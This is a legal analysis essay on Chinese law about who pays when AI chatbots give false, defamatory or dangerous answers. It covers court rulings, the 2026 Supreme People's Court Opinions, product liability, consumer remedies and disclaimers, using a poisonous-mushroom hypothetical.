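Complaints mainly help later victims. 红星新闻 dates Li Xiaoliang's letter to Baidu to 27 September 2024, three days before the answer about the prison sentence, while 人民法院报 puts the complaint after that answer. If 红星新闻 is right, Baidu already knew that its service was linking his name to crimes when it gave the answer. By contrast, OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions a Chinese case in which an AI search platform that had shown links to pirated television programmes escaped liability because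 it acted promptly and had no intent to infringe.

Liang also complained, but only to the chatbot. If a chatbot can't act as the company's messenger when it makes a promise, complaining to it may not put the company on notice either. A user who finds a dangerous answer should therefore use the official complaints channel.

The idea of "content output" may be the most valuable part of the Nanjing ruling for users. In 第一财经's *AI给错答案能起诉大模型平台吗？* (2026), the lawyer Shao Shiwei says that it would be very hard to sue a platform over a wrong answer, because the platform merely makes recommendations according to its algorithm. Her prediction may well be right, given Liang's defeat. But her explanation is hard to reconcile with the Nanjing judgment, which treated the provider as the source of the content, so a company that generates the words "this mushroom is safe to eat" can't easily claim that it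 only passed them on.

Some users' claims against providers will fail because they would have lost the money anyway. 百姓关注's *男子侵权被索赔AI称不调解你稳赢* (2026) reports on a shopkeeper in Xi'an who used a well-known liquor brand's trademark without permission and faced a claim for 50,000 yuan. An AI service assured him that he would pay nothing and should refuse mediation. He followed this advice and read out a defence the AI had written, which the judge found contradictory and legally mistaken. The court ordered him to stop the infringement and pay compensation. The AI's advice did not cause the infringement, so he could at most blame the provider for the difference between the compensation and the cost of a settlement, and nobody knows what settlement the trademark owner would have accepted.

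Tao Qian, a law professor quoted by 法治日报, says users must bear the legal consequences of decisions they make with AI's help. This is a sensible general rule, but it fits the shopkeeper better than someone who received a confident answer about a poison without a warning. Tao also accepts that a provider can be liable if it fails in its own duties.

### People who publish what an AI generates

Courts have been much stricter with people who publish AI text. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (July 2026) describes a March ruling by the Beijing Internet Court on a video about the death of a livestreaming host. The video claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol and worked 15 hours a day, and that the host's team had pressed for more streaming when a doctor advised rest. The host's agency sued for an apology and 30,000 yuan.

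The publisher said that AI had written the script, and submitted a screen recording as proof. According to 北京互联网法院's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), the publisher had asked the AI for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage people to look after their health, then told it to add details from online reports. The court held that the publisher had a duty to verify the result. It found that the publisher had given no sources, had not checked whether the AI's sources were reliable and could not prove the claims about the agency. It ordered the publisher to apologise and pay some compensation.

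The ruling against the Beijing publisher goes further than the Guangzhou judgment against Cao, who had fed false material into an AI tool. According to 羊城晚报's *依法惩治“按键伤企”！* (2026), Cao put the text through seven rounds of generation, and the Guangzhou court also blamed him for failing to check or label the article. The Beijing publisher's instructions contained no invented claims, but it was still liable for using the answer without checking it. A blogger who reposts a chatbot's mushroom tip without checking it does the same thing.

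Courts ruled similarly in two other cases. A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ordered a blogger to publish a statement and pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company, according to 工人日报. The blogger was writing for profit and knew that the text came from AI and might be wrong. The actress Yang Mi won an apology and compensation from a man who had published AI-generated rumours about her. The court in her case said that a publisher has a basic duty to check whether the content is true, according to 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026).

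In all four cases the claimant was a person or company that the text harmed, not a reader who followed its advice. A follower who ate the mushroom on the blogger's advice would have to persuade a court to extend the duty to readers. The extension seems reasonable, because the blogger chose to present the tip as reliable and could have asked an expert first.

The courts thus expect an individual to verify AI text before publishing it, but they place no general duty to verify on the company whose model generated it. One reason for the difference is scale, since a publisher has one article to check and a provider has millions of answers a day. But an ordinary user may have no better way to check a claim than to ask another chatbot, while the provider knows far more about where its model tends to go wrong.

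## Who pays if bad advice causes injury or death?

In China, a provider generally has to pay for an injury or death that follows from its chatbot's bad advice only if the provider was at fault, and the person suing normally has to prove that fault. The main guidance is the 2026 Opinions, which leave open how careful a provider must be.

No Chinese judgment on bodily injury from chatbot advice is well known. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), 人民法院报's account of how the Supreme People's Court drafted the Opinions, mentions two rulings on hallucination, the cases of Liang and the Nanjing lawyer. Neither involved physical injury. A local court may have decided an injury claim without attracting attention, but for now the answer has to come from the general rules on liability.

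### What the Opinions settle

The Opinions are only guidance, but Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they carry significant practical authority. The top court's adjudication committee, its most senior decision-making body, reviewed the draft word by word, so lower courts are unlikely to treat them as mere suggestions.

Article 3 of the Opinions settles the basis of liability by making ordinary fault the default. Zhao explains that the Civil Code also recognises no-fault liability and presumed fault, under which the defendant must prove that it was not at fault. No statute prescribes either alternative for chatbots as such.

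Hospitals are a partial exception. Article 1222 of the Civil Code presumes a hospital is at fault if it breaks the rules on diagnosis and treatment and the patient suffers harm. A hospital that let its AI assistant replace the doctor in an online consultation would have broken such a rule, so if the assistant gave a wrong dose that harmed the patient, the hospital would have to prove it was not at fault. This presumption would not apply to the provider of a general chatbot that gave the same wrong dose.

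According to Zhao, the court chose an ordinary fault standard because heavier liability might discourage innovation while the technology is still young. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the industry (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026)). He approves of the outcome because a company that has done nothing wrong will not have to pay.

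### How judges are to assess fault

Under Article 3, judges are to consider a provider's safety measures and what was technically possible, along with the setting in which people use the AI, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and information are, and the potential risk and its reach.

Some of these factors clearly favour the user who ate the poisonous mushroom. The risk was death, and a popular chatbot may give the same answer to many people. Transparency depends on what the user could see, such as whether the chatbot linked its answer to a reliable field guide that the user could check or simply wrote "safe to eat".

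The software's autonomy could help either side. The provider can argue that no employee chose the words and that nobody could have stopped them in time. The user can reply that a company needs better automatic safeguards if it lets software answer questions about poison without human review. The article does not specify which argument should prevail or how much weight each factor has.

方 (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, lists the standard for judging fault among the parts of the Opinions that courts will find hard to apply. This is a serious gap, because in an injury case it is usually harder to decide what the provider should have done than to decide the basis of liability.

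### Why notice and removal comes too late

Article 7 makes a provider liable if it fails to act promptly on a notice that its model is infringing someone's personality rights. According to the article's heading, judges should be cautious about holding generative AI providers liable. The text from the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) requires the notice to include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity.

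The court adapted this rule from Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which covers platforms that host other people's posts. *规则转译* (孙, 2026) explains that the rule needed changing because a chatbot's answer is not stored on a platform before the model writes it, so the victim often has no link to send and the provider has nothing to delete. Article 7 therefore drops the web address requirement and lets the provider respond by stopping the output or blocking certain prompts.

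Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, defended the rule by saying that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result (Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication*). The rule makes sense for defamation, because a false criminal record does more damage with each new reader, and a quick response to a complaint can prevent most of that damage.

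With bad advice, however, blocking the answer after a complaint can come too late to prevent injury. Suppose a user asks about a mushroom at 6 p.m. and eats it at 7 p.m. If it is a death cap, symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear, so the user is unlikely to have a reason to complain before 1 a.m. Even if the provider blocked the answer within a minute of the complaint, the user would already have been poisoned.

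Article 7 might even harm this user's case. The Civil Code counts life and health among the personality rights, so a provider could argue that the article covers poisoning and that it had no duty before the first complaint. This would stretch the article too far, because it describes one situation in which a provider is liable without excluding others. Under Article 3, judges must also consider the steps a provider took to prevent harm, which would make little sense if its duties began only when someone complained.

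Injunctions under Article 8 have a similar weakness. A court can order a provider to act before trial if someone shows that an infringement of their personality rights will otherwise cause damage that is hard to repair. But a person who believes a dangerous answer sees no reason to seek an injunction, and if they recognise the danger in time, the answer no longer puts them at risk.

### Obvious dangers and private conversations

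Even without notice, an online service is liable together with a user under Article 1197 of the Civil Code if it knew or should have known that the user was infringing someone's rights through the service and did not take necessary measures. Lawyers call this the red flag rule because the infringement is conspicuous. The Opinions contain no such article, but 人民法院报 reports that the adjudication committee did not rule out applying Article 1197 to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement.

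The rule fits a private conversation badly. It is meant for cases in which one user harms somebody else and the service fails to act. In the mushroom case, the only user is the victim, so there is no wrongdoer with whom the provider could share liability. The provider also doesn't normally read the conversation, and most users would object if it did.

A court could avoid the second problem by asking what the provider knew about a type of answer instead of a single conversation. A provider may know from its own tests that its model often confuses edible and poisonous species, even if no employee has seen this user's question. But ordinary fault liability already lets a judge consider that knowledge without treating the victim as an infringer. The committee's statement is therefore most useful to the user as further evidence that the court does not always require a complaint before finding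 a provider liable.

### When a producer pays without fault

If product liability applied, the injured person would not have to prove fault. Under Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Civil Code, a person harmed by a defective product may claim compensation from its producer or seller for injury or property damage (CMS, *Supreme People's Court Issues Interpretation on the Tort Liability Part*).

| | Fault liability | Product liability |
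|---|---|---|
| What the injured person proves | Fault, harm and a causal link | A defect, harm and a causal link |
| Effect of the company's care | No liability if it took enough care | No defence in itself |
| Whom the person can sue | Anyone whose fault contributed | The producer or the seller |
| Money lost on a worthless share | Possible, but hard to recover | Generally outside the rule |

The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. Article 46 defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other property. A product that falls short of national or industry standards for protecting health and safety is defective. *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (黄, 2020) pointed out that China did not yet have complete safety standards for AI products. The 2025 standard for generative AI services doesn't fill this gap for mushroom advice, because a model can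 pass the standard's tests while getting every question about mushrooms wrong.

If there is no suitable standard, a court has to decide how much safety people can reasonably expect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes two Chinese cases on new technology and concludes that courts may look at marketing claims, manuals, disclaimers and the state of the technology. In one case, the court found no defect because the company had clearly told users about the product's technical limits.

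This reasoning could defeat a claim even if a chatbot counted as a product. Nearly every chatbot displays a notice that its answers may be wrong, and a provider would say that no reasonable person expects more. A court should require a more specific warning than that. A notice about possible mistakes doesn't tell the user that the model is particularly bad at telling a death cap from an edible mushroom. (A term that excludes liability for bodily injury is void, but a warning can still affect how much safety a person may expect.)

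Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, a producer also doesn't have to pay compensation if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that scientific knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect. The last defence would be difficult for a chatbot provider because it has known for years that language models give false answers, even if it may not know which answers will be false.

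### Is a chatbot a product?

The Opinions include an article that defines AI products. To decide whether one is defective, judges are to consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. 孙 reads the article as covering AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars. He thinks generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone, so its providers should be liable only if they are at fault. He would require more care from providers of medical and financial AI, but they too would be liable only if at fault.

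The court deals with generative AI services and AI products in separate articles of the document, which supports this reading. The Hangzhou court had already reached the same result for Liang's chatbot.

孙's distinction between direct and indirect harm is less convincing. A medicine with the wrong dose printed in its leaflet is defective, even though the leaflet causes injury only if someone follows it. The error is dangerous because people can be expected to follow the leaflet, just as they can be expected to follow a chatbot that confidently gives a dose.

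Other scholars would apply product liability more widely. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) argues that a product need not be tangible and that information from an AI system can sometimes be one. It proposes deciding by type of system, so a chatbot for writing poems might be treated as a service and a dosage calculator as a product. 宁 and 李 (2020) go further in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, where they class AI as a product and would make its designers liable even when they are not at fault. They wrote before chatbots were widely used, so their proposal does not deal with a general service that answers millions of unrelated questions.

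One reason to favour no-fault liability for bodily harm is that the provider can spread the cost across its users. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users causes 50 poisonings a year, each costing 60,000 yuan. That comes to 3 million yuan, or 0.3 yuan per user. Without compensation, the 50 people poisoned would bear the whole amount. No-fault liability would also give the provider a reason to prevent any error that costs less to prevent than to compensate, even if its competitors did nothing about it.

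The opposing argument is that providers might protect themselves by refusing every question about health, which is the cheapest precaution. That would have stopped the man in Wuhan from learning that his mother's test result was critical. The cost of liability is also much harder to predict than the example suggests, because a single update can introduce the same error into thousands of conversations. A large company might be able to absorb or insure that risk, but a small business that built an app on someone else's model might not.

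A compromise would limit no-fault liability to bodily injury from services that companies promote for dangerous decisions, such as choosing a dose or identifying wild food. There would be far fewer claims, and each provider could decide whether to enter that market. This would probably require legislation. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* recommends that China draft its AI law and revise the Product Quality Law together so that the two are consistent.

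### The mushroom claim: duty and breach

As the law stands, the user who asked a free, general-purpose chatbot about a wild mushroom has to prove fault.

The provider almost certainly owed this user some duty of care, because it offered answers to the public and could foresee that people would ask what is safe to eat. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, a question about personal safety also calls for a conspicuous warning at the right moment. Offering the service for free doesn't remove the duty. The Civil Code reduces a driver's liability towards someone who rides for free in a private car, but it has no similar rule for free software.

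Breach is harder to prove, because a false answer is not enough. The user needs to identify something the provider should have done. For example, without having anyone check millions of answers by hand, the provider could have programmed the chatbot never to confirm from a description that a wild mushroom is edible, or to put a warning directly beside the answer.

Evidence about competitors would help. If nine of ten rival chatbots refuse to call the mushroom safe, the provider has fallen below the industry's normal level. If all ten call it safe, the provider can say it followed industry practice, which might have been enough in Hangzhou. But under Article 3, what was technically possible also matters, so a judge could find a whole industry careless, at least where the missing safeguard was simple and the danger was death.

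In *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, 刘瑞爽 (2025) proposes a more precise test for medicine. Legislation would give operators of medical AI specific compliance duties and set a "reasonable AI" standard. A court could then compare a system with a competent one of the same kind, much as it compares a doctor with a competent doctor. The standard would be hard to keep up to date, because a model that was reasonable two years ago may be a poor one now.

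### Causation and damage

The user must show that the mushroom caused the illness and that the AI's answer led them to eat it. Doctors may be able to establish the first link from leftovers or laboratory tests. The times of the conversation and the meal are good evidence of the second, as is a message such as "the AI says it's fine, I'm cooking it now".

The provider may argue that the user had already decided to eat the mushroom, or that the user described white gills as brown and the chatbot answered correctly about a different species. A description error would not necessarily defeat the claim, because people who can't identify mushrooms often describe them badly, and a careful provider would allow for that.

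The user's decision to eat the mushroom should not break the causal link either. The test in Hangzhou was whether such conduct would ordinarily lead to such harm, and people who ask whether a mushroom is edible ordinarily want to eat it. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that replaces it. A botanist who uses a chatbot to confirm an identification still relies mainly on their own knowledge, but a beginner may have no other information. The paper also proposes a presumption of causation, which Chinese law does not have for chatbot advice.

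Damage is the easiest part of the claim to prove. Article 1179 of the Civil Code covers medical and nursing costs, travel for treatment and lost income, among other things. Someone who paid 60,000 yuan to the hospital and lost 8,000 yuan in wages would claim 68,000 yuan. If the injury caused a permanent disability, they could also claim disability compensation.

If the user dies, close relatives can sue for funeral costs and death compensation. The basic compensation is 20 times the average annual disposable income of urban residents in the region where the court sits. If that average is 55,000 yuan, the compensation is 1.1 million yuan. The multiplier falls by one for each year of age over 60, so the family of a 70-year-old would receive half as much. For people aged 75 or over, it is five. Relatives may find causation harder to prove, because the user can no longer explain whether they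 relied on the advice and the conversation may be on a locked phone.

### The user's own carelessness

Under Article 1173, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. The provider in the mushroom case would have a good argument for a reduction, because Chinese health authorities regularly warn people not to eat wild mushrooms they can't identify, and the chatbot's interface probably warned that it could make mistakes.

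The size of the reduction depends partly on how careless the user was. An adult who ignored a warning beside the answer was much more careless than a 15-year-old who saw none. If a court put 40% of the responsibility on the user, the claim for 68,000 yuan would be reduced to 40,800 yuan. The law sets no fixed percentages, and another court could reasonably choose 20% or 70%.

If the provider argues that everyone knows wild mushrooms are dangerous, it also admits that the danger was obvious to it when it designed the chatbot. It should then have to explain how it addressed that danger.

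A guest who ate the mushroom at the user's table would be in a better position. The guest may not have known about the chatbot, and could sue both the host who cooked the meal and the provider. When people separately cause the same harm, Article 1172 generally makes each pay according to their responsibility, or equally if a court can't determine their shares. 央视新闻 reports that the Opinions apply this article to accidents involving driver-assistance systems, where the driver and the companies behind the car may share the loss. The host is like the driver in that both rely on a machine while someone else is exposed to the danger.

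### Proving it

A complete record of the conversation, preferably with the time and app version, is better proof of what the service said than a single screenshot, which may leave out a question that steered the model. Proving that the provider was careless is harder, because the provider holds the evidence.

Article 17 of the Opinions may help a user without a lawyer, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof. According to 人民法院报, the adjudication committee strengthened the article so that judges must explain to the parties what evidence they need and guide them in producing it. On technical questions, judges must make full use of appraisers, expert assistants, technical investigators and lay assessors.

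According to 孙, a court may also collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain. If the party that controls electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. For instance, the user could ask for internal test results on mushroom identification. If the provider had them and refused to hand them over, a judge could presume that they showed frequent errors.

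The Opinions place a more definite duty on developers in copyright cases. A claimant must first show that the AI produced content substantially similar to a protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data, training process and how the model works. Li Jian, a presiding judge at the Supreme People's Court, explained that outsiders can't obtain this evidence, as 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports. A user poisoned after following AI advice has the same problem, but the court has not extended the rule to injury cases. 宁 and 李 propose a similar rule that would make the producer disprove a design defect.

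Repeated tests may be the user's best way around the problem. 孙 notes that courts assessing AI-generated evidence should consider how the prompt was designed and whether repeated tests give consistent results. If an expert asked the same question 20 times and the chatbot called the mushroom edible 14 times, this would be good evidence of a recurring fault that the provider could have found in its own tests. One wrong answer in 20 would be weaker evidence, although a 5% chance of calling a deadly mushroom edible is still high. The user should arrange the tests quickly, because the provider may update the model.

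The user has a serious claim but cannot count on winning. The outcome will probably depend on whether the chatbot gave a specific warning and whether the user can point to a simple safeguard that the service lacked. Even if the user wins, the court will probably reduce the damages for the user's own carelessness.

### If the answer came from a foraging app

A specialised foraging app would have to meet a higher standard of care. Its provider invited people to ask about wild food, so the provider could hardly argue that it did not foresee the question or had too many other subjects to cover. A court would compare the app with other identification tools instead of general chatbots. The user would also look less careless, because they used the app for its advertised purpose.

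Sun's view would still require proof of fault. But the argument for product liability is stronger for this app than for a general chatbot, because the app has a specific use and its accuracy can be tested against known species. The Hangzhou court relied on the absence of both features when it classed Liang's chatbot as a service. The app is also easier to describe as something made for sale if users pay for it.

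The app may depend on another company's model. If the model was reliable but the app business connected it to a faulty species list, the fault lies with the app business. If the model's supplier knowingly concealed the errors, it may share the liability. A developer that released the model free of charge as open source has a better defence. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that courts may excuse those who provide free open-source code and openly describe its functions and safety risks. The court placed this rule in the intellectual property part of the Opinions, so it is uncertain how far the rule protects a developer from an injury claim.

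### If someone had complained earlier

Suppose instead that the user asked the original general chatbot, but another person had reported the same mistake two weeks earlier. That person had recognised the mushroom, not eaten it, and sent a screenshot through the official complaints channel.

The report may not count as a notice under Article 7, because the chatbot had not infringed the sender's rights. This hardly matters for ordinary fault, because the provider knew about the error and had two weeks to correct it.

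A partial response would be harder to judge. The provider might have blocked answers that used the mushroom's scientific name but missed the local name the user typed. Two weeks is long enough to look for other common names, so a court could still find the response inadequate. The court should be more lenient if the complaint arrived ten minutes before the user's question.

### If a handheld scanner gave the answer

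In the last variation, the user buys a handheld scanner for 300 yuan, points its camera at the mushroom and reads "edible" on the screen. The scanner is a product made for sale, so product liability applies. The user doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless and can also sue the shop, which is useful if the maker is bankrupt or abroad.

The user still has to prove a defect. A scanner that identifies deadly mushrooms as food seems unreasonably dangerous, especially if the maker promises reliable identification on the box. The maker's best defense would be that it clearly warned users not to eat anything based on a scan. To accept that defense, a court would have to explain what other use buyers were supposed to have for the result.

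The scanner shows a weakness in the physical test for AI products. It injures people in the same way as the chatbot, by displaying a false statement that they believe. Yet even if both use the same model, only the scanner's user can recover damages without proving fault. The scanner is bought and has a narrow purpose, which justifies some difference in treatment, but the same can be true of an app.

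The scanner may work correctly when the shop sells it in March but begin to misidentify mushrooms after an online update in August. This creates another difficulty, because the maker could argue that the defect did not exist when it put the scanner into circulation. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that courts should take updates and self-learning into account when they apply this defence. 黄, writing about criminal liability, observes that makers of AI products keep control over them through their servers and can disable or repair them remotely. Since the maker can still change the scanner after the sale, it should not be able to rely on the scanner's condition when it was sold.

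## What can a consumer claim, and how?

Under China's Consumer Rights Protection Law, passed in 1993 and revised in 2013, a consumer can claim a refund, compensation for harm and, if the provider deceived them or knowingly offered something dangerous, punitive damages. These rights are most useful to someone who paid for a service or bought it because of an advertisement. A user who eats a poisonous mushroom on a free chatbot's advice gains much less from them and will usually still have to prove that the provider was at fault.

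### Is the user of a free chatbot a consumer?

Someone who uses a free chatbot for everyday needs is probably a consumer under China's Consumer Rights Protection Law. Article 2 protects people who buy or use goods, or receive services, for the needs of daily life, and it doesn't say that they must have paid. Someone who asks a chatbot what is safe to eat for dinner fits this description. The Xi'an shopkeeper who asked about a trademark claim does not, because he was asking for his business. The law is less clear about someone who asks which shares to buy. Investing isn't obviously a daily need, but Article 28 imposes duties on businesses that provide securities, insurance and banking services, so the drafters must have meant to protect some financial customers.

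Article 7 of the State Council's implementing regulations for this law, in force since 1 July 2024, requires goods and services to be safe even when a business supplies them free, and gives rewards, gifts and trials as examples. This makes it harder for a provider to argue that a person who pays nothing is not a customer. A chatbot that is always free isn't quite a reward, gift or trial, but it would be odd to exempt it from a safety requirement that covers free trials.

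A paid subscription removes most of the doubt, at least for private use. It also gives the user a price to recover and a basis for fraud damages, which the law sets at three times the price. For a free chatbot, that amount is zero. The user could invoke the 500-yuan minimum, but a court might decide that it doesn't apply when the user paid nothing.

### The remedies and what each requires

| What the consumer can ask for | Article | State of mind the provider must have had |
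|---|---|---|
| A safe service, with clear warnings of danger | 7, 18 | None for the duty itself |
| Truthful information about the service | 8, 20 | None for the duty itself |
| A refund, repeat performance or compensation for lost property | 52, 53 | Depends on the contract or another law |
| Compensation for injury or death | 49 | Fault, on the usual reading for services |
| Three times the price, and at least 500 yuan | 55, first paragraph | Intent to deceive |
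| Up to twice the loss, on top of compensation | 55, second paragraph | Knowledge of the defect |

An injured user's most appealing option is to argue that Article 49 makes a business liable without fault, but this will probably fail. The article requires a business to pay medical costs and lost income when its service injures someone, and it doesn't mention fault. The 2026 Opinions require fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and the user could claim that Article 49 does. However, Article 48 leaves liability for defective services to other laws unless the consumer law itself provides otherwise, and Article 49 reads more like a list of what a business must pay than a rule on when it must pay. The argument is still reasonable, and no well-known chatbot case has tested it.

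Articles 49 and 55 also protect "other victims", except in the paragraph on fraud. The guest who ate the mushroom at the user's table can therefore rely on these provisions even if they never used the app.

### Truthful information about what?

Article 20 requires a business to give true and complete information about its goods and services, and to answer customers' questions about their quality and use truthfully. It covers only what a business tells people about its own products, so it doesn't outlaw every hallucination. If a chatbot calls a death cap edible, the false statement is about a mushroom rather than the provider's service. Article 20 would fit much better if the user had asked whether the chatbot could identify mushrooms reliably and it had falsely answered yes.

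The warning that the China Consumers Association, the national consumer body, published on 5 August 2026 reflects the same distinction. In its analysis of complaints from the first half of the year, the Association reported an increase in complaints about AI. 工人日报 lists three kinds: customers could not get past an AI agent to a person, businesses refused to honour what their AI had promised, and general-purpose chatbots got facts or rules wrong. The Association said chatbot errors on subjects such as airline refunds, legal claims and financial services led people to make bad decisions that cost them money. The published accounts do not give the number of complaints about AI.

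One complaint came from a used-car buyer named Gong. According to 经济日报's *AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026), the seller's official AI agent told him that the 28,700 yuan price included transfer and registration fees. After he paid a deposit, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily report, adds that he demanded his deposit back.

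Other businesses in this position told customers that an AI's answer did not represent the company. The Association rejected that excuse. It said that an AI agent can't be legally responsible, but a business that uses one in its operations makes the agent's output part of its service. This is consistent with the Hangzhou ruling on Liang's chatbot, which left open the possibility that a company could be bound by promises from software it had set up to make them. Gong's seller had set up its agent to explain prices.

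The Association treated general chatbots differently, warning that their answers generally don't bind the merchant they describe and telling consumers to confirm anything important through the merchant's official channels. A traveller who cancels a flight because a general chatbot promised a full refund therefore probably can't hold the airline to that promise. The only other party to claim against is the chatbot's provider, but the Association did not say that the provider should pay. The Association's opinion doesn't bind courts, though a judge may find it persuasive.

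### When is a false answer fraud?

A false answer is rarely fraud because fraud has to be deliberate. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the Civil Code's general provisions, a person commits fraud by intentionally giving false information, or intentionally hiding the truth when they have a duty to disclose it, and so causing someone to enter a transaction under a mistaken belief. A provider whose model generates a false dose did not intend the error. A subscriber also normally sees the answer after paying, so they can't have paid because of it.

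The lawyer Shao Shiwei told 第一财经 that a user would struggle to sue over a wrong answer, partly because of this absence of malice. That is a good reason to expect claims for triple damages to fail, but not claims for injury, because a careless person can be at fault without malice.

The 2026 Opinions support punitive damages for one use of AI against consumers. Yicai Global reports that buyers can claim them when a seller fraudulently uses AI to impersonate a celebrity in a sales livestream. In such cases, a person deliberately deceives buyers, using the software only as a tool.

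Advertisements are more promising for consumers, because a company writes them before anyone pays. A slogan like "Your smartest health companion" is too vague to be false, but "99% accurate on medical questions" is a checkable factual claim. If the company's own tests showed 82%, it knew the claim was false. If it never ran a test, it knew it had no basis for the number, and a court could infer intent from that.

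A harder case is a company that advertises its model's 99% score on a multiple-choice medical exam. The score is accurate, but it can mislead because patients don't ask multiple-choice questions. Under the State Administration for Industry and Commerce's *Measures for Penalties for Infringing Upon the Rights and Interests of Consumers* (2015), a business that misleads consumers by exaggerating its service's performance commits fraud, and the rules don't require separate proof of intent. These are only ministry rules on fines, though, so the consumer should cite them but also look for evidence that the company knew its advertisement would mislead.

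A consumer harmed by false health advertising may be able to sue more than the business. Under Article 45, those who design, produce or publish a false advertisement for a service that affects life or health are jointly liable with the business if consumers are harmed. So is a person who recommends the service in the advertisement. A well-known doctor who appears in an advertisement for an "AI family doctor" therefore has good reason to check the test results first.

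### Knowing about a dangerous defect

The second paragraph of Article 55 allows punitive damages when a business supplies goods or services it knows are defective and causes death or serious damage to health. In *我國消費者保護懲罰性賠償的新發展*, the civil law scholar 楊立新 distinguishes these damages from those for fraud, which arise from the contract and are based on the price. The 2013 revision raised the existing fraud damages from one times the price to three. Damages for a known defect arise from the injury and are based on the loss, so they could be large even if the service was free.

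This paragraph of the law also expressly covers services, so the Hangzhou court's refusal to treat a chatbot as a product would not by itself defeat a claim. The user would still have to show that the service was defective, and the law gives no test designed for chatbots.

The main obstacle to claiming more than ordinary compensation is proving that the provider knew about the problem. A court will probably ask whether it knew about this kind of error, since every provider knows that language models make mistakes and a general test would cover them all. Internal tests in which the model repeatedly confused the death cap with an edible species would be strong evidence, as would an earlier complaint that the provider read and ignored. A provider that should have known but didn't was careless, which supports only ordinary compensation.

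### The sums for a 200-yuan subscription

Suppose a health app sells a yearly subscription for 200 yuan and advertises "99% accuracy, proven on real patients", but the company has never run such a test. A subscriber who read the advertisement before paying can claim three times the fee, or 600 yuan, and ask for the 200 yuan back. The refund is based on Article 148 of the Civil Code, which allows a deceived party to ask a court to cancel the contract, generally within one year of discovering the deception.

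If the app then gives a wrong dose and the subscriber takes it, the subscriber has a separate claim for the injury. The table shows the result with no injury, with a short illness that costs 35,000 yuan, and with permanent kidney damage that costs 300,000 yuan. In the last column, the provider also knew that its app made this error.

| Claim | No injury | Short illness | Permanent damage, known defect |
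|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Damages for fraud | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Compensation for injury | 0 | 35,000 | 300,000 |
| Damages for a known defect | 0 | 0 | Up to 600,000 |
| Total in yuan | 800 | 35,800 | Up to 900,800 |

For fraud involving a 100 yuan subscription, a consumer would receive the minimum of 500 yuan in damages instead of 300 yuan, which is three times the price. The minimum makes no difference once the price exceeds about 167 yuan.

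To recover the first 800 yuan, the subscriber has to prove that the advertisement was false and led them to pay, but not that the app ever gave a bad answer. The claim for 35,000 yuan instead requires proof of fault and causation, whether or not anyone lied. If a court found the subscriber 20% to blame for the illness, the 35,000 yuan would fall to 28,000, but the 800 yuan should stay the same. The totals assume that a court would award both kinds of punitive damages in one case, which a provider would certainly contest.

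Some people in China buy goods they know are falsely described in order to claim damages. *Chinese Professional Consumers at 30* (2024) traces the practice to the triple award and to official rewards that are too small to motivate whistleblowers. Someone who subscribes to 20 health apps for this purpose will find fraud hard to prove, because the false claims didn't deceive them.

### Do disclaimers work?

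Disclaimers in an AI service's terms tend to warn that answers may be wrong, exclude liability for any loss, or refuse refunds. 点石AI, a small reseller of access to other companies' models, says in its terms that the output is "for reference only" and that its paid AI products are non-refundable.

A provider drafts the terms that limit its liability in advance and users can't negotiate them, so they are standard terms under Article 496 of the Civil Code. The provider must take reasonable steps to draw attention to them. If it doesn't, and the user therefore fails to notice or understand a term, the user can argue that the term never became part of the contract. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2023 interpretation on contracts, the provider has to make these terms stand out, for example with a different font, and a tick box or pop-up is not enough by itself.

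DeepSeek (2026) asks users to "carefully read and understand" its English-language terms, last updated on 27 March 2026, before using its services. This request covers the whole document, so it would do little to draw attention to any one exclusion. The terms also provide that if a function has its own rules and they conflict with the general terms, "the provisions of the Specific Terms shall prevail". A user with a complaint about one function should therefore check whether it has separate terms.

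A clearly displayed term can still be void. Article 497 of the Civil Code voids standard terms that unreasonably reduce the provider's liability or restrict the other side's main rights, and Article 26 of the consumer law does the same for terms that are unfair to consumers. Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any exclusion of liability for personal injury.

"For reference only" is the disclaimer most likely to be valid under these rules, because it describes the service without excluding any liability. It may also help the provider show that it warned users. "We accept no liability for any loss" is invalid against a user who was poisoned. It is more likely to be valid against someone who bought a worthless share on the chatbot's advice, though a court could still find it unfair. "No refunds" shouldn't protect a seller who lied to get the sale.

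Striking out a disclaimer only removes a defence, so the poisoned user still has to prove fault.

### From saved evidence to a complaint

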